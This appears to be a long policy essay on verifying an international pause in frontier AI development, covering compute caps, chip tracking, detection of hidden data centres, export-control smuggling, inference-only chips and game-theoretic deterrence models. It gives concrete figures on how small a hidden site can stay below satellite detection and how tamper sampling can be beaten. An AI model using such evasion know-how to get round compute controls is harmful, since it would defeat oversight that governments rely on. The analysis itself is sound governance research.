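*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them. Four include a cap on the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model. One sets the cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$, so the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). They want to postpone AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. They would let people keep using existing models but ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and authorities would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above $10^{22}$. Several existing models exceed the $10^{24}$ ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1,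 a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre gives the example of a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP and a register of all training runs above $10^{25}$. The largest current runs are close to that ceiling. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip performed $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the run took 4 to 6 × $10^{26}$ FLOP, and probably more, since the newest chips are faster. Scher and colleagues' proposed ceiling is about 500 times lower than this estimate.

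A ceiling on computing power that is close to the level needed for a dangerous system leaves little warning. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases this argument on the fact that developers now get help from their own models. If each model speeds up work on the next, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it. A violator who starts from a higher ceiling therefore has a shorter distance to go and covers it faster. But a low ceiling, like a low limit on nuclear tests, can be broken by small violations, which are harder to detect and which more people could commit.

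Some proposals also limit how much hardware anyone may run without supervision. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. Aguirre's licensing rules would start at $10^{18}$ operations a second, or roughly a thousand H100s at full speed.

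### Monitored chips and new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They argue that as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. Existing proposals focus most on chips that are already monitored.

One arrangement proposed as sufficient for monitoring AI chips keeps every chip in a monitored building. Inspectors have continuous access, tamper-proof cameras record the equipment, and instruments measure its power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. If they still can't tell whether a chip is doing forbidden work, the operator has to switch it off. Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains this rule and requires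 continuing checks that the chip stays off.

A lower ceiling on computing power doesn't make monitoring much harder technically, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but it raises the cost by adding more sites and more possible violators. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident partly because cutting the power to a whole building always works. That seems right as engineering, but a government whose banks and hospitals depend on the building may still prefer to accept some doubt rather than cut the power.

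New chips are easier to track than most dangerous goods because few companies make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused inspection, other governments could cut off its supplies.

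The nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan could order centrifuge parts from ordinary workshops, but nobody can get the parts for a lithography machine that way. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, note that ASML needs 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship each machine. A secret factory making simpler chips might become possible if the compute needed for a dangerous system fell far enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so hidden data centres would remain the more pressing problem.

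### Finding hidden chips

If inspectors track all new chips, they need to search only for those that already exist when the agreement begins. Most of these should enter the system through declarations. To estimate how many might go undeclared, Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributable to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of these 4.5 million could also be traced with more work, leaving about a million untraced.

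A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI located sites that hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. It was looking for large sites and used public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so an intelligence agency could presumably locate a much larger share.

Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping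 container.

The evidence for 10 megawatts as the threshold for detecting data centres is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The sample included only four smaller ones, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, and the classifier missed them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

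Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. With the threshold at 0.1 megawatts, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

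All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They have no good estimate of what concealment can achieve, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Other researchers are more optimistic. The computer scientist David Krueger, who co-wrote a proposal for pausing AI, reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that his team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian, who also co-wrote the proposal, is confident because companies record expensive equipment when they buy it, sell it or deduct its cost from their taxes. A firm that hid $10 million of computers from the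 tax office would give up a large tax saving.

That is persuasive for companies but less so for governments, since a government that plans to cheat controls its own tax office. Its purchases would still appear in foreign manufacturers' records, at least if it bought the chips openly. Even a 99.9 per cent success rate would miss about 20,000 of 20.2 million chips. These would hardly matter if they were scattered among thousands of small owners, but a single violator who held all of them could do much more. A violator with a choice will also put its forbidden work wherever monitors are least likely to look.

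### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a violator has a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips. Each can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at peak, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that, or $4 \times 10^{14}$. Together the chips perform $4 \times 10^{18}$ useful operations a second. They would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three days and $10^{25}$ in about a month, but $10^{27}$ would take 7.9 years.

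A high ceiling therefore looks quite safe at first, because nobody can break it quickly without a site that satellites would find. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after $t$ years a violator with $N$ chips can build a system that would now take $10^{27}$ FLOP in

$$\frac{10^{27}}{N \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 3^{t}} \text{ seconds}.$$

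For 10,000 chips, this comes to 107 days after three years.

| Hidden chips | Starting now | Starting in 3 years | Starting in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 289 days | 11 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 107 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 2.9 years | 119 days |
| 100 | 790 years | 29 years | 3.3 years |

A violator that waited about two years for better algorithms and then trained for eleven months would finish in 2.9 years, instead of the 7.9 years it would need if it started at once. The ceiling therefore protects against this site for less than three years.

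In this example, a site would currently need about 79,000 chips to do the work in one year. If that number falls to a third each year, after nearly two years it will drop below 10,000, where satellite detection begins to fail, and after three years it will be about 2,900.

The rate of three a year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024 Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of five to fourteen months for the halving time. If it halves every five months, the one-year site would shrink to 10,000 chips after about 15 months. If it halves every fourteen months, that would take three and a half years. Later estimates vary widely, and some are several times faster.

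These estimates cover years when thousands of researchers tested ideas on more and more chips and published many of the results. Progress would probably slow under a pause, and a small secret team would miss some of the advances still being made. The calculation also assumes that the violator has the data and the engineers, and that its chips work together without long interruptions. But the violator might start with a stolen or published model and need only part of the compute. I trust the direction of the result more than any particular date.

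Governments could respond by lowering the limit. To keep forbidding the same capability, a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have to fall to about $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ after three years. Lowering it would not help governments find the smaller sites that can now break the rule. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, which might keep the limit effective for longer than better satellites would. This ban would be harder to verify, because ideas don't need an electricity supply that inspectors could monitor. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

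### Export controls and smuggling

Controls on AI chips are already in force, though some chips get through. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. China never agreed to these controls and admits no inspectors to check them, so they resemble the suppliers' arrangements for nuclear goods more than a treaty. According to IFP, a Washington think-tank, the H100 and the newer H200 chips exceed the rules' performance threshold almost tenfold.

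Chips above the threshold have reached China anyway. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China and elsewhere. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 chips. On the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, which makes the penalties for smuggling them a weaker deterrent.

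The middle estimate for smuggled chips is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips. That much leakage might be acceptable for a trade control, but it is fourteen times the number of chips at the hidden site in the example, and more than Fithian's lower figure for the chips that trained Astra. The smuggled chips probably went to many separate buyers, who used them for ordinary business. If they had all gone to one secret programme, they would have defeated a ceiling on training.

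The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other factors. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, which suggests that the controls have at least limited how much China can get. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the Americans, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow closely behind. Smuggled chips are only one of the forms of help it lists. Chinese developers also train on the answers of American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested, so even perfect chip controls would not cut off all the help.

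In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They distinguish checks on where a chip is, who buys or rents it, and what it does. The American export control office could carry out these checks itself or leave them to exporters and accredited auditors.

Location is probably the easiest of these to check remotely. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slower reply proves little, since the network may be busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where its owner claims, and inspectors have a reason to visit a chip that repeatedly fails the test. It works only for chips that can answer securely, and it does not detect a forbidden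 customer renting a correctly located chip over the internet.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement, which is one practical argument for building them now, even for people who oppose the export controls. But chip controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own supply chain, where chips would be harder to track. Fithian says that China has come closer than any other country to building the whole supply chain at home but still depends on foreign components.

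### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed what they call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are practically useless for training new ones. The pause might last ten years, during which people could keep using approved AI systems.

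The new chips would restrict operations that are needed to train a model but not to run a finished one. Makers could go further and build the structure and weights of one approved model into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause in AI development would remove this drawback.

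The proposal addresses a weakness of simpler pauses. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains, compute keeps growing even during a pause that everyone respects, so a secret advance would reach the frozen frontier sooner. If all new chips can only run approved models, that growth no longer helps a violator train new ones. Theft and smuggling also matter less, because no one can train a model on an inference-only chip.

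The plan would phase out existing chips as replacements arrive. Until then, governments would have to register them and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian considers this manageable because only a large violation would matter. To go well beyond Astra, he and his co-authors write, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend to be serving customers all that time.

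How long this stays true depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell threefold a year for ten years, the total reduction would be about 59,000-fold, and a single H100 could do in 16 months what takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable. But even if the compute needed halved only every fourteen months, the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, about 200 chips could do the same work in a year by the end of the pause. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the possible length of a pause depends on gains in training efficiency, and that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide.

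An inference-only chip could even contribute to those gains, if approved models are good enough to do research on algorithms. Holliday says AI systems could not improve themselves by training successors on such chips, which seems right, but they might still find methods that make a small hidden stock of old chips more useful. A ten-year pause would probably need both new hardware and some limit on how approved models are used or on the research itself.

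Inference-only chips also have to be hard to use for training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rated such chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. They noted that users could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at it. Violators would then work hard to overcome the restrictions.

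Holliday says that the plan assumes both the United States and China want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. Eichengreen and colleagues add that the census of existing chips has to be thorough enough, inspectors have to watch the factories closely, and regulators have to stop the developers of approved models from exploiting the protected monopoly they would gain. They also suggest internationally supervised "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training chips for declared and open work. These would be useful to science, but they would also preserve the skills and hardware that a government needs to leave the pause quickly.

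### Showing compliance without showing secrets

AI is hard to monitor because the evidence of compliance is on the same chips as the secrets. Inspectors want to know whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, but its operator wants to hide its model weights, methods and customers' data, and a government may run military work on the same machines. A rival could also use a full list of data centres to choose what to bomb or hack, which is an example of the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

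Some checks almost entirely avoid the conflict between verification and confidentiality. An inspector who confirms that a chip is switched off learns nothing about what it used to do. Limits on the connections between chips reveal nearly as little, because inspectors need to examine only the network. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a group of chips answering customers' questions (inference) can work mostly by itself. If operators cap the traffic between groups, large training runs slow down greatly but most inference can continue. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that new training methods that need less communication are eroding this difference.

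A licence built into a chip can limit how much the chip computes without recording what it computes. The chip performs a set number of operations, then stops until it receives a new code. This keeps the owner's work secret, but whoever issues the codes could shut down part of another country's economy by withholding them, so a rival government would have to trust the issuer a great deal.

More informative checks use cryptography. During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model and gives inspectors a short fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but the developer can't later alter a copy without changing its fingerprint. Inspectors choose random stretches of the run, and a sealed computer inside the data centre repeats them and reports only whether the results match the saved copies.

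The sampling rule for cans of plutonium can be used to estimate how much computing inspectors would have to repeat. Suppose an operator divides a year's computing into 1,000 blocks and misreports 100 of them to hide a forbidden run. Repeating 23 random blocks gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one misreported block. If the operator misreports only ten, inspectors have to repeat 206 blocks, about a fifth of the year's computing, for the same chance. Two honest runs of the same job can differ slightly through rounding, so inspectors have to allow small mismatches and accept some risk of false alarms. Both governments also have to trust the sealed computer, which is difficult when one country's companies design most of the chips.

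Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes something closer to financial auditing for agreements that slow AI down without stopping it. Each company would log every job on its chips and publish how much of its compute went to each purpose. Outsiders would see the totals but not the individual jobs. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts the share used for research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent serving customers. Dean and Larsen say the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

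An error of 6 per cent is small enough for checking whether research has fallen from two-thirds of a company's compute to a fifth, but it is more of a problem for enforcing a ban on large training runs. If it means that a developer with a million H100s could misreport what 60,000 of them were doing, those chips would perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 16 months. Plutonium accounting at very large plants has the same weakness, because a small percentage error there can be a large amount of plutonium.

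Most of these tools are not ready, and Fithian expects them to take some time to become solid. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then let the data centres restart for permitted work. Governments could enforce a pause without these tools, but they would have to give up much of the AI that people already use, so fewer governments would agree to it.

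## Deterring a secret advance in AI

Suppose the United States and China agree to pause frontier AI development, but each could still hide a data centre too small for satellites to recognise. The pause then depends on both governments expecting to lose by cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models such a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind it. Either can secretly resume development. If the other detects this in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race.

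### The payoffs from a pause

Gan gives each of two countries a payoff for every outcome. Survival is worth 1, and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries expect to share equally if they both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens to a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Payoff after costs |
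|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 3 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds | 20% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 3 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 1 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, though both would prefer the pause.

Monitoring changes this by making an unanswered breakout less likely. If the other side has a chance $q$ of catching a cheater in time, the cheater gets 1.0 with that probability and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating does not pay when

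$$1.0\,q + 3.2\,(1-q) \le 2.5, \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \frac{0.7}{2.2} \approx 0.32.$$

This is the earlier deterrence condition with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5.

The response window is initially 12 months, because the follower would need that long to overtake a leader that stayed paused. If monitors make $m$ findings a month on average, at random times, their chance of at least one within $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. A 32 per cent chance within 12 months requires an $m$ of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Monitors that slow could therefore still deter a secret programme.

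Iklé doubted that a cheater would fear a response that only brought back the situation without a treaty. In this example, that response is enough to deter cheating, because the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and a country loses that gain when the other side restarts. The threat is also credible, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

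### Deterrence and worst-case protection

A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that attempts a breakout anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Gan therefore treats deterring an attempt and stopping one as separate standards. To hold the chance of success to $\beta$, monitors need at least $\ln(1/\beta)/w$ findings a month. Monitoring that produces $m$ findings a month costs each country $27m$, and each gains only 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month.

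| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings a month, with a 12-month window | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 0.384 | 10.4 |

Even if the two countries spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, about half of all attempts would succeed. Reducing that to a tenth would cost more than three times what they are willing to pay.

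How much this matters depends on how likely an attempt is. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a government tries despite the odds, the chance of a successful breakout is 3.4 per cent at the deterrence level and 0.5 per cent at the stricter one. A government might try because it overrates its ability to hide, or because it values control over AI more than its rival realises. The most monitoring the parties would adopt could deter a government that valued an unanswered breakout at up to about 3.9. Deterring a government that valued one at 5 would require a 63 per cent chance of detection, which is more than that monitoring would provide.

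The model's response also protects against only one kind of worst outcome. When one country advances alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but it rises to 40 per cent if its rival catches it and restarts. An attempt therefore carries about a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe if monitors have a 32 per cent chance of catching it, and a 38 per cent risk if they have a 90 per cent chance. Better monitoring still helps by discouraging attempts and by preventing one country from gaining control over the other. But once an attempt has begun, someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would want a response that stops the cheater's programme, which a race does not do.

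### Why the response window shrinks

The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. In Gan's example, copying accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at first. Copying contributes less as the gap closes, because less is left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, each has 16 times as much after two years. The model assumes diminishing returns, so research is only four times as fast, and copying doesn't speed up. Even so, a secret programme started after two years would catch up in less than half the time it would have taken at the start of the pause, although the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed.

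| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the last column falls below 1.0, the payoff from a race. That happens after 18.9 months, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Monitors could still deter cheating at 24 months, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

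This date is very sensitive to the circumstances. The table shows how it moves when one thing in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
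| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not copy it | Never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ends as scheduled at 36 months and the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, deterrence would require a window of nearly 14 months, which is longer than the parties have even on the first day.

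In the last row, a follower with the leader's computing power would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month lag, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is awkward for chip controls and for rivals who want equal terms. If the rivals are also equally capable, either could move ahead as soon as it cheated, so a pause between them can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan estimates that the pause never holds if a lead equivalent to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, and that it holds for 12.4 months if a decisive lead takes a year of such progress.

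Short pauses are one way to avoid the problem. In the main example, the follower can't overtake during a 12-month pause, because the leader restarts on schedule. If the countries then renewed the pause, the second could last about 8.6 months by the same reasoning, and the third about 6.5. The leader could check its lead before committing to each renewal. But the countries would have to renegotiate more and more often, and this schedule wouldn't stop the leader from cheating.

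Another way is to stop adding chips that can train models, as the hardwired pause would. Better algorithms would then be the main threat to the window.

### Which inputs are guesses

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the catastrophe probabilities and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgements. The group's 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed is also a judgement. The 12-month window for a secret advance by the leader is another assumption. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, the pause might hold for only 12.4 months.

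A less obvious assumption is that a follower wins as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated for the full 36 months while the leader waited did pull ahead, but the leader restarted on schedule and reached the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's data centres.

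The benefit of the pause depends even more on what happens afterwards. In the simulations, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can then make the other's AI safe. If the second country's programme continues, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

The model also treats every finding as true, which leaves out false alarms and disputes like the one over the 9M729 missile. Its reasoning about time still holds despite these limitations. If the parties keep adding chips, inspections that were fast enough at the start will eventually be too slow.

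### When fear of catastrophe helps

A government has less reason to attempt a secret advance if it expects the result to be disastrous for itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this point to dispute the view that states are in a prisoners' dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every intellectual task. They argue that racing adds so many risks, including war and loss of control, that it is generally in nobody's interest, though it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

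With the numbers above, if a country thinks that advancing alone carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 20, an undetected breakout is worth 2.7 to it, and a 12 per cent chance of detection deters it. If it puts the risk above 34 per cent, it would prefer the pause even if nobody could catch it breaking out. If both countries put the risk that high, each would only need to convince the other that it did.

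Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American think-tank, reach a more cautious conclusion with a different model in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). They find that expecting to share in the catastrophe partly deters a state from cheating. Where a state cheats purely to reach AGI first, only detection will deter it. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep the system safe may therefore see little risk in going ahead alone, even if its trust is misplaced.

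Fear of catastrophe can also weaken a country's threat to resume racing if its rival cheats, and the pause depends on that threat. Suppose one country values survival at 10 instead of 1, with everything else in the example unchanged. It would not want to cheat, because the pause is worth 10.6 to it and an undetected breakout is worth 10.4. But if its rival cheated, waiting would be worth 7.8 and racing only 6.4, so it would not resume racing. A bolder rival that knew this could cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

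Gan finds the same effect when he replaces the game's mild risks with those from his own simulations, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather wait than race, so its threat to race is not credible. After about six months of safety research, racing is safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Two very frightened rivals may not need a threat, and two confident ones can threaten each other, so the hardest case is probably a cautious country facing a reckless one.

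### Oversight at home

A government can't prove that its companies are keeping to a limit if it doesn't know what they are doing. RAND's model therefore starts with each state deciding how much to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what domestic policy requires. The states then choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. Sytsma and Moon conclude that without domestic oversight, rivals can't credibly promise restraint, even if both want it.

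Their proposed oversight includes registers of computing power, licences, data-centre audits and incident reports. They want governments to treat these as part of national security as well as regulation. The reporting rules in the EU and New York could become a small part of such a system, though they were written for other purposes.

Building this system is risky for a state when the other may not follow. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, that it requires both to build the system, and that the burden of building it is 1 for the first state and 2.5 for the second. The first should build it if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will too, while the second needs to be about 83 per cent sure. Two states that both prefer restraint can therefore fail to reach it because of doubt alone, and the state that finds transparency more burdensome decides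 the outcome.

This gives the first state a reason to help its rival. If technical assistance or a shared monitoring platform reduced the second state's cost to 1.5, it would need to be only 50 per cent sure. RAND suggests such help, along with verification methods that confirm compliance without exposing secrets. Some of the cost is political, however, and a government that runs military and commercial work in the same data centres may be reluctant to be open whatever equipment its rival provides.

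### Penalties short of a race

In the payoffs above, a country that restarts gains 0.4 if its rival is cheating but loses 1.5 if the rival is innocent, so it should restart only if it is at least 79 per cent sure of cheating. If it is less sure, it needs a milder response, such as demanding access to a suspicious site and then halting chip deliveries if the other side refuses.

Each month spent on milder steps leaves one month less in the response window. If the steps delay a restart by two months, the pause in the main example holds for 10.9 months instead of 18.9. The parties can save time by agreeing on the steps in advance. War on the Rocks recommends that they also define a significant breach beforehand, to avoid arguing about it when one occurs.

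Extra penalties can also strengthen the threat of a race. If sanctions reduce a cheater's payoff by another 1.0 after detection, leaving it with nothing, a 22 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. With the same monitoring costs, the pause would hold until about month 31. But if the parties relied on the heavier penalty for deterrence and cut monitoring to that level to save money, a party that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 78 per cent of the time, because penalties don't help detect cheating.

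Chips could enforce some of the rules themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added processor that can report what the chip has done or stop it from breaking a rule. They think an agreement based on such chips might be fairly stable, because fast verification would leave a cheater little time before the others left the agreement too. Rival blocs could reduce the fear of sabotage by the designer if each supplied one of two processors and the device locked whenever the outputs differed. That protects against a secret back door, but it also seems to let either bloc disable the other's chips by making its own processor produce wrong outputs.

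Such rules fail if a government can secretly tamper with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand, which gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. The chance would be above 99.9 per cent for a batch of 10,000, the size of the hidden site in the earlier example. But someone who wants to copy a powerful model may need to compromise only one device, so this test is much better at preventing a secret training run than a theft.

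All these penalties deter less as AGI approaches. Suppose that a secret advance is worth 10 to a state, that exposure would bring a penalty of 6 a year until AGI arrives, and that monitors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it immediately. With five years to go, the expected penalty is 15 and the state complies. With three years to go, it is 9 and the state cheats. In the last 20 months, even certain detection would not deter it. Penalties also weaken as AGI approaches in RAND's model. The effect depends on what states believe, so rivals who wrongly think that AGI is a year away will behave as if it were.

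RAND therefore proposes terms that make a state's position after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand. A treaty might promise a share of the economic gains to every member that complied and exclude any that cheated. If a state would lose 12 by being excluded, a 50 per cent chance of detection would add an expected penalty of 6, which wouldn't shrink as AGI came closer. In the example with three years to go, the total expected penalty would rise to 15, which is enough to deter cheating.

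If AGI let a cheater dominate the other members, nobody could make the cheater give up its share. Such terms would work better against a cheater who fails, or if the winner still needs others' markets and chips. RAND advises developing the terms early, while the threat of ordinary penalties can still back them up. The promise also has to be credible to members that fall behind, because they would depend on the winner to keep it.

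### The threat of sabotage

States could also respond by attacking the cheater's programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state that made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods would range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres. If every state expected to be sabotaged, none would make such a bid.

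Unlike a race, successful sabotage would stop the dangerous programme without starting a second one. But it may deter less. If the pause continued after the attack and the cheater had lost only equipment worth 0.5, the cheater would end with 2.0, and deterring it would require a 58 per cent chance of detection instead of 32. Sabotage also requires more information. A government can restart its own research once it knows that its rival is cheating, but it can't attack a data centre it hasn't found. The threat is therefore better suited to a large, open programme than to the kind of hidden site that could undermine a pause.

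Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher calls the idea useful and thought-provoking but says the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. This seems right if the aim is to stop a superpower's whole AI industry. A cyberattack on one training run is easier to imagine, but it might cause a delay of only weeks, and the victim would rebuild with better defences and admit fewer inspectors. Iran likewise restricted inspectors after the 2025 strikes.

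Sabotage could become routine even when nobody has broken an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a one-time prisoners' dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Root finds that a shared existential risk could make cooperation possible. Neither side can punish the other later in a one-time game, so the model probably exaggerates how often rivals would sabotage each other, though not how tempted they would be to do so.

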